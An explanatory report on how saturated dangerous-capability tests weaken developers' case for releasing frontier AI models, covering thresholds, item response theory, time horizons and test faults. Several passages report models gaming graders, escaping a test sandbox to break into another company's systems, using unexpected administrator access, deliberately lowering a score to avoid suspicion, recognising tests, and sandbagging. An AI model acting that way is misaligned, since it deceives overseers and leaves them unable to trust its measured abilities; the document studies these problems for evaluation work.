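# Saturated dangerous-capability tests and growing uncertainty as reasons to pause or restrict the release of an AI model

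## How do tests for dangerous abilities decide whether a model is released?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before releasing a new one, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. For several years, a low score was the main argument that a model was safe to release. The strongest models now score too high on many of these tests for developers to make that argument, a condition researchers call saturation. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, so developers do not know whether it is.

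How a developer responds to the results depends on its safety framework, its written policy on severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. These safeguards are filters on the model's answers, monitoring of its use, checks on who gets access, and security against theft of the files that make up the model. Developers usually report a new model's tests, abilities and safeguards in a system card.

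Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that an obedient model may help a malicious user do something harmful, while another may break rules trying to be useful and endanger nobody. Sometimes ability and inclination combine, as in an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models undergoing a hacking evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

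### A virology test, from feared harm to release

The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for biological weapons describes a model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use one. Nobody can test for that directly without committing a crime, so testers use a proxy, a safer task that requires some of the same skills. One widely used proxy, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through laboratory work and seldom write down, and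 that the answers were meant to be impossible to find online.

Anthropic set its threshold for the test at 22.1%, the average score of expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions from their own sub-fields. That figure applies only to this test. The capability threshold is about whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and no single score is enough to determine whether a model has crossed it.

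A low score also means little unless testers have drawn out the model's best performance. This work is called elicitation, and it uses prompts, tools, time and sometimes extra training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes fairly typical measures. The company tested versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, gave them search tools and extra room to reason, studied their failures to improve the prompts, and counted the best score from any version. On the virology questions, that score was about 48%, more than twice the expert average.

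Anthropic uses most of its evaluations to help rule out a dangerous capability, which means finding that a model is below the threshold for it. A low score supports that finding. If the model scores high, the test can no longer help rule the capability out, but Anthropic says explicitly that a high score does not by itself show that the model has crossed the threshold. To show that, the company uses "rule-in" tests, which have a higher bar. One set of longer virology tasks is used for both purposes. A score under 50% rules the capability out, a score above 80% counts as a sign that the model has it, and a score in between means more evidence is needed.

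People then decide whether to release the model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's specialist teams wrote up the results, a separate internal team criticised their report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme, and released it with the AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for the lower threshold. Outside experts gave advice, but Anthropic made the decision itself.

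A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, lists versions of SecureBio's virology test among the evaluations used by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. When models saturate the test, all four companies lose the same evidence at about the same time.

### The inability argument

The reasoning that leads from a low score to a release is the inability argument: the model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out a full version for hacking, in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reduced to its bones and applied to the virology test, the argument runs:

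1. A model that could help a novice make the weapon would also be able to do the proxy task.
2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
3. The model failed the proxy task.
4. Therefore the model cannot help a novice make the weapon, and the developer may release it without special safeguards against that harm.

If the harm requires a skill that the model lacks, the model can't cause the harm. That logic is sound, so any weakness must be in the premises, where Goemans and colleagues spend most of their effort.

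To make the proxy a real requirement for the harm, they start with the "easiest" routes to that harm, those that demand the least ability. For example, a technical non-expert might use a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. If a model cannot help even there, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. They then use hacking exercises as proxies to test whether the model raises the non-expert to the level of the next class of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". They acknowledge that this method covers only known kinds of attack. For novel kinds, they rely on monitoring after release.

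The premise that tests reveal a model's full ability is weaker. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything it can do. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. With better tools and prompts from another project, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The inability argument was therefore never a proof, even when models were doing badly. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess the risk of human misuse, provided the testers are better than the attackers at finding what a model can do.

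When a test is saturated, the third premise no longer holds, because the model now passes the proxy task. The argument then fails to support its conclusion, however good the proxy and however thorough the elicitation, though the conclusion may still be true. Being able to do the proxy task is only one of several requirements for causing the harm, so a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous. In biology, for example, CSIS notes that a model may give sophisticated laboratory guidance without supplying any materials or doing any physical work.

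Several researchers expected this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on a model's inability to do dangerous things, and that later ones could not because models would eventually cross the thresholds. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* collected the views of people who work on evaluations. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan, then at METR, said developers would instead need to show that a model cannot do dangerous things while people are watching it very closely, which means testing the countermeasures as well as the model. He thought the industry was "not at all" ready for that. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute had already written that nobody could yet build a full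 safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the day.

Events have mostly borne them out, though less neatly than Shlegeris's sentence suggests. Later in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower weapons threshold, and it released the model under the stronger safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In 2026 Anthropic could still argue from inability at the higher threshold, but the argument was weaker. It concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short by relying mainly on expert judgement and on uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It also repeated an earlier admission that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". By July 2026 the premise about full ability was also in doubt. Chan, who had left METR, told Axios in *The people testing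 AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models were cheating more on tests and learning to recognise when they were being evaluated.

### What a developer can decide

A developer that can no longer argue from inability has more choices than release or refusal. From the most open to the most closed, the main ones are:

- General release without special safeguards, the ordinary result of a successful rule-out.
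- General release with safeguards, as with Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.
- Release in two forms. In September 2026 Anthropic offered one model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with looser safeguards in sensitive fields, to vetted people and organisations as Claude Mythos 5.1.
- Restricted release to selected users only. Claude Mythos Preview went in April 2026 to partner organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.
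- Internal deployment only, in which the developer's own staff use the model and the public cannot. Mythos Preview spent about six weeks in this state before its partners got access.
- A pause in training. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain conditions for halting development.

A developer that publishes a model's files for anyone to download cannot take them back, and Goemans and colleagues conclude that the safety case for such a release must cover risks further into the future. Keeping a model internal does not remove the risk either. Someone could steal it, and Barnett and Thiergart note that a powerful model with harmful tendencies could do damage during training or internal use. Anthropic seems to have taken this seriously with Mythos Preview, the first model whose behaviour it reviewed for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely.

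### Four grounds for holding back

Developers restrict models for different reasons, which public debate tends to treat as one. The simplest reason is that tests have shown the model can do something harmful. Another is that the tests can no longer show that the model is below the danger threshold, although nobody has shown that it is above it. A developer may also accept the findings about a model's abilities but consider its safeguards too weak for them. Or the model may have broken rules or deceived testers, which is evidence more about its inclinations than its abilities.

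Each ground for restricting a release calls for a different remedy. If nobody has ruled out a danger, better tests could do so. They would not fix a demonstrated danger, which calls for stronger safeguards, or misbehaviour, which requires the developer to change the model or contain it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar distinction in *Claude Mythos*. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, as a general precaution because it did not know what the model could do, whereas Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of a specific capability.

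The main subject here is danger that has not been ruled out. Developers usually respond to it with precautionary treatment, applying the protections of a threshold without finding that the model has crossed it. Opus 4 is a fairly pure case of this. Most decisions are more mixed, and the one on Mythos Preview has elements of all four grounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model attributes the restricted release largely to a danger shown, the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied strong filters anyway. It was still developing the safeguards that a general release of such models would need. It had also seen rare cases of the model taking clearly disallowed actions,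 and even rarer cases of the model apparently hiding them, but did not give these as its reason for the restriction. A footnote in the card states that Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction.

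## What does it mean for a dangerous-capability test to saturate?

Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Developers use "saturate" for three situations. The model may have reached the highest score a test allows. It may have passed the score below which the developer could rule out a danger, even though higher scores are still possible. Or it may have beaten the human experts whose results were used for comparison. These situations are easy to confuse, partly because one model can be in all three at once on different tests, but the developer loses something different in each.

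### A score at the ceiling

Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 hacking challenges from four competitions. Each challenge requires breaking into a deliberately flawed system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 60% of single attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 on 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93%. Two months after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview tried 35 of the challenges ten times each and succeeded every time. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer learn enough about frontier models from Cybench, and began to consider whether to keep reporting tests of this type.

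How soon a test reaches its ceiling depends partly on how many attempts the testers allow. Opus 4.6 already had a perfect score on Cybench if one success in 30 attempts was enough. That rule is generous, because a model that solves a challenge on only one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30. The rule still makes sense for some purposes, since a real attacker can often try again. But a developer who wants to see differences between strong models has to look at success rates on single attempts, and Mythos Preview reached the ceiling on that measure too.

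A test cannot rank models that reach its maximum score, and this has already confused a public argument. In spring 2026, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that both models were close to the maximum score on many of the tests. When Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The margins of error overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview, 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the older tests barely showed it.

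The highest achievable score can also be below 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer as written and some grading programs reject correct answers. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its grader had marked successful Cybench solutions as failures, so its newer figures for older models may differ from those it published earlier.

The highest achievable score on a test can be hard to determine. CyberGym gives a model descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software and requires it to reproduce each one. In February 2026 Anthropic counted it among the hacking tests that Opus 4.6 had saturated, although the model scored only 66%. Mythos Preview then scored 83%, so the test could evidently still distinguish the two models. The remaining 17 points may not all be attainable. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague, so it treats 95%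 as a perfect score. It suspects that even this is too high, because the instructions do not make clear that the model must use only the flaw described. ExploitGym, a newer benchmark with 898 flaws, estimates that only 60 to 70% of them permit the kind of attack that counts as a success, so Epoch treats 65% as the highest achievable score.

Faults like these can do more harm in a test meant to rule out a danger than in an ordinary benchmark. If faulty questions limit every model to 85% and the developer sets its threshold at 90%, no model will ever reach the threshold, and the developer will keep treating each failure as evidence of safety. Faults may also cast doubt on a score above the threshold. In February Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was its first model to cross the rule-out threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set. By April it had dropped the set, citing new concerns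 about how the tasks were specified and scored.

### Past the line that ruled a danger out

Anthropic also tests whether a model could take over the work of AI researchers or greatly speed it up. The concern is that AI systems could help build better AI systems, creating a feedback loop that makes progress too fast for anyone to assess the risks. For Opus 4.6, the capability threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By the time of Mythos Preview, a new version of the safety framework had changed the threshold to the ability to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or to dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

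The tests for this danger are programming and research tasks. For most of them, Anthropic estimated how many hours a skilled person would need to reach a given result. Anthropic published these scores for the two models:

| Task | Bar, and the human effort it represents | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 4 times faster (1 hour); 200 times (8 hours); 300 times (40 hours) | 190 times | 399 times |
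| Forecast a time series (a lower error is better) | Error below 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | More than 4 times faster (4 to 8 hours) | 34 times | 52 times |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | Score above 12 (4 hours) | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Write a compiler, which translates code for a computer to run, for an unfamiliar language | 90% of the complex tests (40 hours) | 65.8% | 77.2% |
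| Second suite of small research projects | 0.6 (no estimate in hours) | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Most of these scores have plenty of room to rise, and they still separate the models. The speed-up on low-level code, for example, roughly doubled from one model to the next. Anthropic kept reporting the tasks with open-ended scores to allow such comparisons, and dropped tasks scored between 0 and 1 because recent models all did about equally well on them. But the company could no longer make the inability argument, that the model lacked skills that speeding up AI research probably requires. How far the model beats the bar doesn't affect that argument, because nobody has worked out what a 399-fold speed-up on the low-level code task implies about replacing a researcher.

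The compiler task is an exception. Anthropic states that Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all these tasks, but its figures show a pass rate of 77.2% on this one, below the threshold of 90%. The model passed every 4-hour and 8-hour threshold and two of the three 40-hour thresholds. One could therefore still argue that it cannot reliably do one particular week-long programming job. That would be weak grounds for ruling out a danger, especially as the pass rate had risen by eleven percentage points in two months. Anthropic used neither this argument nor the tasks the model passed, and based its verdict mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model.

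The second suite shows how abruptly a test can stop ruling out a capability. Anthropic had set the bar at 0.6, which it considered conservative but admitted was subjective. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. A score of 0.599 would have counted as strong evidence that the model was below the capability threshold, but 0.604 called only for "closer scrutiny". The model's ability did not change abruptly at the bar. The same is true of Opus 4.6 on the low-level code, where it fell just short of the 8-hour bar with Anthropic's standard tools but reached a 427-fold speed-up with experimental ones, passing the 40-hour bar.

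This danger is no longer so remote that developers can leave it to future tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR published a heavily redacted study in November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The company's threshold describes this sort of change, and none of the scores in the table could have confirmed it or ruled it out.

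### Better than the experts

On SecureBio's virology questions, the human virologists averaged 22.1% and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, which is still well below the maximum. In the version Anthropic used, a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. The test also still distinguishes between models, since Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7%.

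An expert average is a natural threshold because a model that knows less than a virologist is unlikely to be a good substitute for one. Once a model scores above that average, though, the developer has no second threshold to watch for, and it is unclear whether it should start to worry at twice the experts' score or at three times. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a set of questions on unusual problems in biological engineering. Biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on a subset of them, and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The company conceded that it was unclear where a passing score should lie, and did not treat the test as strong evidence in either direction.

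A developer can postpone the problem by comparing the model with the best experts as well as typical ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, had given 57 people from the top of its field a task that involved analysing biological sequences and designing better ones. Anthropic set one bar at the 75th percentile of this group and another at the score of its best performer. Mythos Preview's average score across its attempts passed the lower bar but not the higher one, so the test could still show whether the next model improved relative to people. Anthropic also has at least one biology test that no Claude model has passed. It concerns the screening that companies carry out when they make DNA to order, and Mythos Preview did worse on it than two of its predecessors.

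### Why a top score does not prove danger

The proxy task is only one of the requirements for the harm, so failing it is good evidence that a model is safe, but passing it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Anthropic described the sequence-design task as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of the ability to design novel biological sequences. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic went further, stating that saturation "is not indicative of harm" and means only that the test can no longer rule out the dangerous capability.

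If every dangerous model would pass a test and some harmless ones would fail it, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous. The increase is smaller when more harmless models would pass. Suppose, for illustration, that before the test a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. If only one harmless model in ten would pass, a pass raises that probability to 71%. If nine in ten would pass, it rises only to 22%. A failure brings it to zero in both cases. So the first model to pass a hard test is cause for real concern, but a developer learns very little from another pass when nearly every recent model passes, which is roughly the case now for Cybench and the virology questions.

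The number of harmless models that would pass a test depends on how much causing harm requires beyond what the test measures. In biology, that includes hands-on laboratory skill, materials and the practical constraints of working in secret. Anthropic describes these as difficult to quantify. The experts it has surveyed generally think that hands-on skill matters, though some think people overstate it as a barrier. If those experts are right, a model with a good score is closer to being dangerous than most developers assume. The gap is different in AI research, where a test task has a clear goal and an automatic score, but a researcher has to decide which question is worth a month's work and whether the answer is any good.

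### What a perfect score leaves unknown

Even if the developer knew how dangerous a given level of ability would be, a saturated test would also leave it unsure of the model's level. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that examiners use to measure ability from answers to questions, can be used to quantify that uncertainty.

The theory places test-takers and questions on a single scale. A test-taker has an ability θ, and a question has a difficulty b. The question also has a value a, its discrimination, which describes how sharply it separates people above its difficulty from people below it. The probability of a correct answer is

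P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. It approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as it falls below. The information that a whole test provides about someone's ability is the sum, over all its questions, of

a² × P × (1 − P)

and the standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the estimated ability, is one divided by the square root of that sum. The important part is P × (1 − P). It is largest, at 0.25, when the test-taker has an even chance, and it shrinks towards zero when the answer is a foregone conclusion. An examiner learns nothing about a mathematician from her ability to add two and two.

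On a test of 40 questions, each with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with ability 0 has a P of 0.5 on every question. Each question contributes 0.25, so the total information is 10 and the standard error is 0.32. For a model with ability 4, P is 0.982 and each question contributes less than 0.018, so the total information drops to 0.71 and the standard error rises to 1.19, nearly four times as large.

On average, a model with ability 0 gets 20 questions right and a model with ability 2 gets 35, an obvious difference. If both models' abilities rise by four units, the averages become 39.3 and 39.9. The gap in ability is still two units, but evaluators could hardly ever detect it from the scores.

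If the model gets all 40 right, the formula for the error no longer works, because the ability that fits the answers best is infinite. It is still possible to find how low the ability could be without making a perfect score very surprising. The probability of 40 correct answers is P⁴⁰. This equals 5% when P is about 0.928, which corresponds to an ability of 2.55. A weaker model would get full marks less than 5% of the time, so 2.55 is a 95% lower bound. There is no upper bound, because every increase in ability makes a perfect score more likely. The developer would therefore know that the model had passed a danger threshold of 2, but not whether it had passed one of 5.

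Barnett and Thiergart also argued that tests establish only lower bounds, but their concern was ability that testers fail to draw out. With saturation, the limit comes from the test's questions, and would remain even if testers drew out the model's full ability.

Adding more questions of the same difficulty helps little. If the test has 400 questions instead of 40 and the model answers all of them correctly, the lower bound on its ability rises to about 4.9, and there is still no upper bound. Harder questions are far more useful, but someone has to write them. For a model at ability 4, ten questions of difficulty 4 add as much information as about 140 more easy ones, and they cut the standard error from 1.19 to 0.56. Anthropic had too few hard benchmarks when it placed about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on a common scale. Most of the benchmarks lay below the level of Mythos Preview,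 which left a wide margin of error around the model's score.

In real tests, the uncertainty is generally larger than this formula gives. The calculation treats every answer as independent evidence, but Mythos Preview's 350 successes on Cybench were ten attempts at each of 35 questions, so they shouldn't be counted as 350 questions. It also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, when a model might be superb at finding flaws in software but mediocre at planning an attack. Opus 4.6, for example, passed most of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research but narrowly missed an easier one, solving an average of 21.24 of 45 difficult software problems when it needed more than 22.5.

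### Time horizons at the edge of the suite

METR tried to build a measure that would last longer than a fixed set of questions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)* introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is how long people with the relevant expertise typically take, not how long the model takes, which is usually shorter. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

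METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new results, describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve is S-shaped, as in item response theory, but uses human time in place of difficulty. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

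To find that point, METR needs tasks on which the model fails as well as tasks on which it succeeds. A model that can do almost everything in the suite fails too few tasks for METR to locate the far end of the curve with any precision. METR reached this stage in May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 hours (a long working day) to 55 hours (well over a working week), and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

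The next month METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and obtained three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic tools. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
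|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None published |

Each rule has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it could have learned the most from, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, but it had to base that judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

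A horizon of 16 hours would be hard to interpret even if METR could measure it precisely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with item response theory, and let the data determine how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons thus required little improvement in ability, but this is no reason to dismiss growth above half an hour, where all the recent frontier models are.

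METR has since made its suite harder. On 20 November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at work that required judgement. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

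In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that this weakness undermines forecasts based on METR's chart. He thinks benchmarks contain tidier work than people do in real jobs because a program has to be able to mark each task as right or wrong. He cites figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI, in which models handle much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. METR accepts much of this argument, and has itself found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when it is scored automatically. If Naam is right, a long horizon is weaker evidence of danger than it appears. But a developer that wants to rule out the danger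 still needs a test that a dangerous model would pass and a harmless one would fail, and the untidy work Naam has in mind is the hardest kind to mark.

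## What else makes a model's true ability uncertain?

A test that a model has not saturated can still give the wrong score. A developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs if the score is too low, or restrict a harmless one if the score is too high. Anthropic's accounts of how it tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview include both kinds of error.

### What testers fail to draw out

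Testers seldom draw out a model's best performance, so the model looks weaker than it is. Researchers call this shortfall the elicitation gap. Much depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. On the low-level code task, the experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 190-fold to 427-fold, about as much as replacing the model with Mythos Preview did. Anthropic took this as a sign that tooling, rather than any basic limit, was holding back some of Opus 4.6's ability. The exact ratio between the two scores is less reliable, because they are the best of repeated attempts and the older Opus 4.5 had already reached 252-fold with the standard scaffold.

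The choice of tools also affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer. The model scored 57.5% with a general-purpose scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with the general-purpose scaffold, so it led by 7.9 points or 0.7 points, depending on which scaffold GPT-5.2-Codex used. Testers also can't assume that the highest settings give the best score. On another benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort but 59.5% at maximum effort.

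Test results also depend on how much time and computing power the model is given. Outside testers who tried Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks found its performance still improving when it reached the token limit, the cap on how much text a model may process during a task. The model failed to complete an attack on one network, which simulated industrial equipment, but more tokens might have helped, so the failure is poor evidence that it could not have done it. Another outside group gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. The testers blamed the missing one partly on the model's weak judgement and partly on lack of time. Anthropic describes both sets of results as lower bounds on the model's ability.

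Trials with people can mislead in the same way. Anthropic asked biologists to write a protocol for a difficult virology task with a model's help. Those using Opus 4.6 had three days and made 6.6 critical errors on average, while those using Opus 4.5 had four days and made 5.6. This looks like a small decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but the difference in time makes the comparison nearly useless. The extra day probably did not change Anthropic's conclusion, since its threshold for concern was fewer than 1.8 errors.

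### Faults in the tests

While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that its software had been limiting all models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can consider at once), even those that could handle a million. A fault like this lowers scores, as did the grader that rejected correct Cybench solutions. Anthropic repeated the affected tests on Opus 4.6 and found no reason to change its earlier conclusions.

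An automated check of Opus 4.6's research tests found more problems, including grading failures and errors in how the software validated answers. Anthropic thought these made little difference because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score. Repeating the test this way protects against occasional failures, but not against a grader that rejects the same correct answer every time.

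Some faults raise scores instead. If a test's questions and answers are on the internet, they may end up in a model's training data, letting it answer from memory. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 mathematics competition, and Anthropic suspected that this kind of contamination had helped. Unpublished tests, such as Dyno Therapeutics' sequence-design task, largely avoid the problem.

Developers may miss some faults, which then go uncorrected. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic admitted that it had discovered some oversights late, that these oversights had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and that it was not confident it had found them all.

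### Cheating

Undetected cheating makes a model look stronger than it is. In its AI research tests, Anthropic caught Mythos Preview cheating in two ways that the company had not seen before. In a task about training a small language model faster, the model moved the work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, so the timed part only looked up the result. In the forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use to mark its answers and trained its forecasting system on that data. Anthropic excluded the attempts it had flagged and had people check every top score.

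Removing attempts in which a model cheated can make it look weaker than it is, because it might have completed the task without cheating. METR also had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Test scores are also harder to interpret when a model declines to cheat. In several research tasks, Mythos Preview found an unfair way to get a high score, decided on ethical grounds not to use it, and submitted a worse answer, which sometimes scored zero. That score may be a fair measure of the task, but it doesn't show that the model had found a way around the test.

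The case that most worried Anthropic combined both errors. Mythos Preview used administrator access that the testers had not expected it to use, found the correct answers to a forecasting task, and built several solutions from them. It could have submitted an almost perfect one, but its written reasoning shows that it chose a less accurate one because perfection would look suspicious. Seeing the answers made its score too high, even though it deliberately scored lower than it could have.

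### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently in each. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about where it came from. The transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to a test. The researchers then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

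These figures have their own elicitation gap, because questions that work well for one model can work badly for another. Using the same set for all of them understated awareness by up to 0.08. All the models Li and colleagues compared for this rated conversations produced by Claude models as more like real use, so the source of the transcripts can change the rankings. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts and nine models, had a top result of 0.83, but it used different transcripts and questions. The trend within each company is therefore better evidence of growing awareness than the rise from 0.83 to 0.89.

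A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested unprompted. Li and colleagues cite two findings from 2025 on how often models do so. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. During Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, the rate at which it mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%.

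Counting such remarks misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Anthropic looked for this awareness with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed awareness of a test, usually without mentioning it in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In the company's own coding work, about 0.3% of turns showed such awareness, or seven out of roughly 2,700. The two settings also differ in their stakes, which are rarely as high in everyday coding as in those conversations.

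When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity related to test awareness in an early version of the model, bad behaviour increased modestly, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. So awareness had probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was. That finding concerns what the model is inclined to do. In a test of ability, awareness could lower the score if the model held back, or raise it if the model used its knowledge of the test to cheat. None of these measurements shows how often either happens in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

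### Underperforming on purpose

A model that hides its true ability, which is known as sandbagging, looks weaker than it is. This doesn't require a scheming model, because poor training could also cause it. For example, a developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge but only teach the model not to show it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the best test of whether evaluators would notice sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models were harmless, but the team gave some of its models odd habits,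 such as overusing double negatives, to confuse a second team, which had to work out which models were sandbagging.

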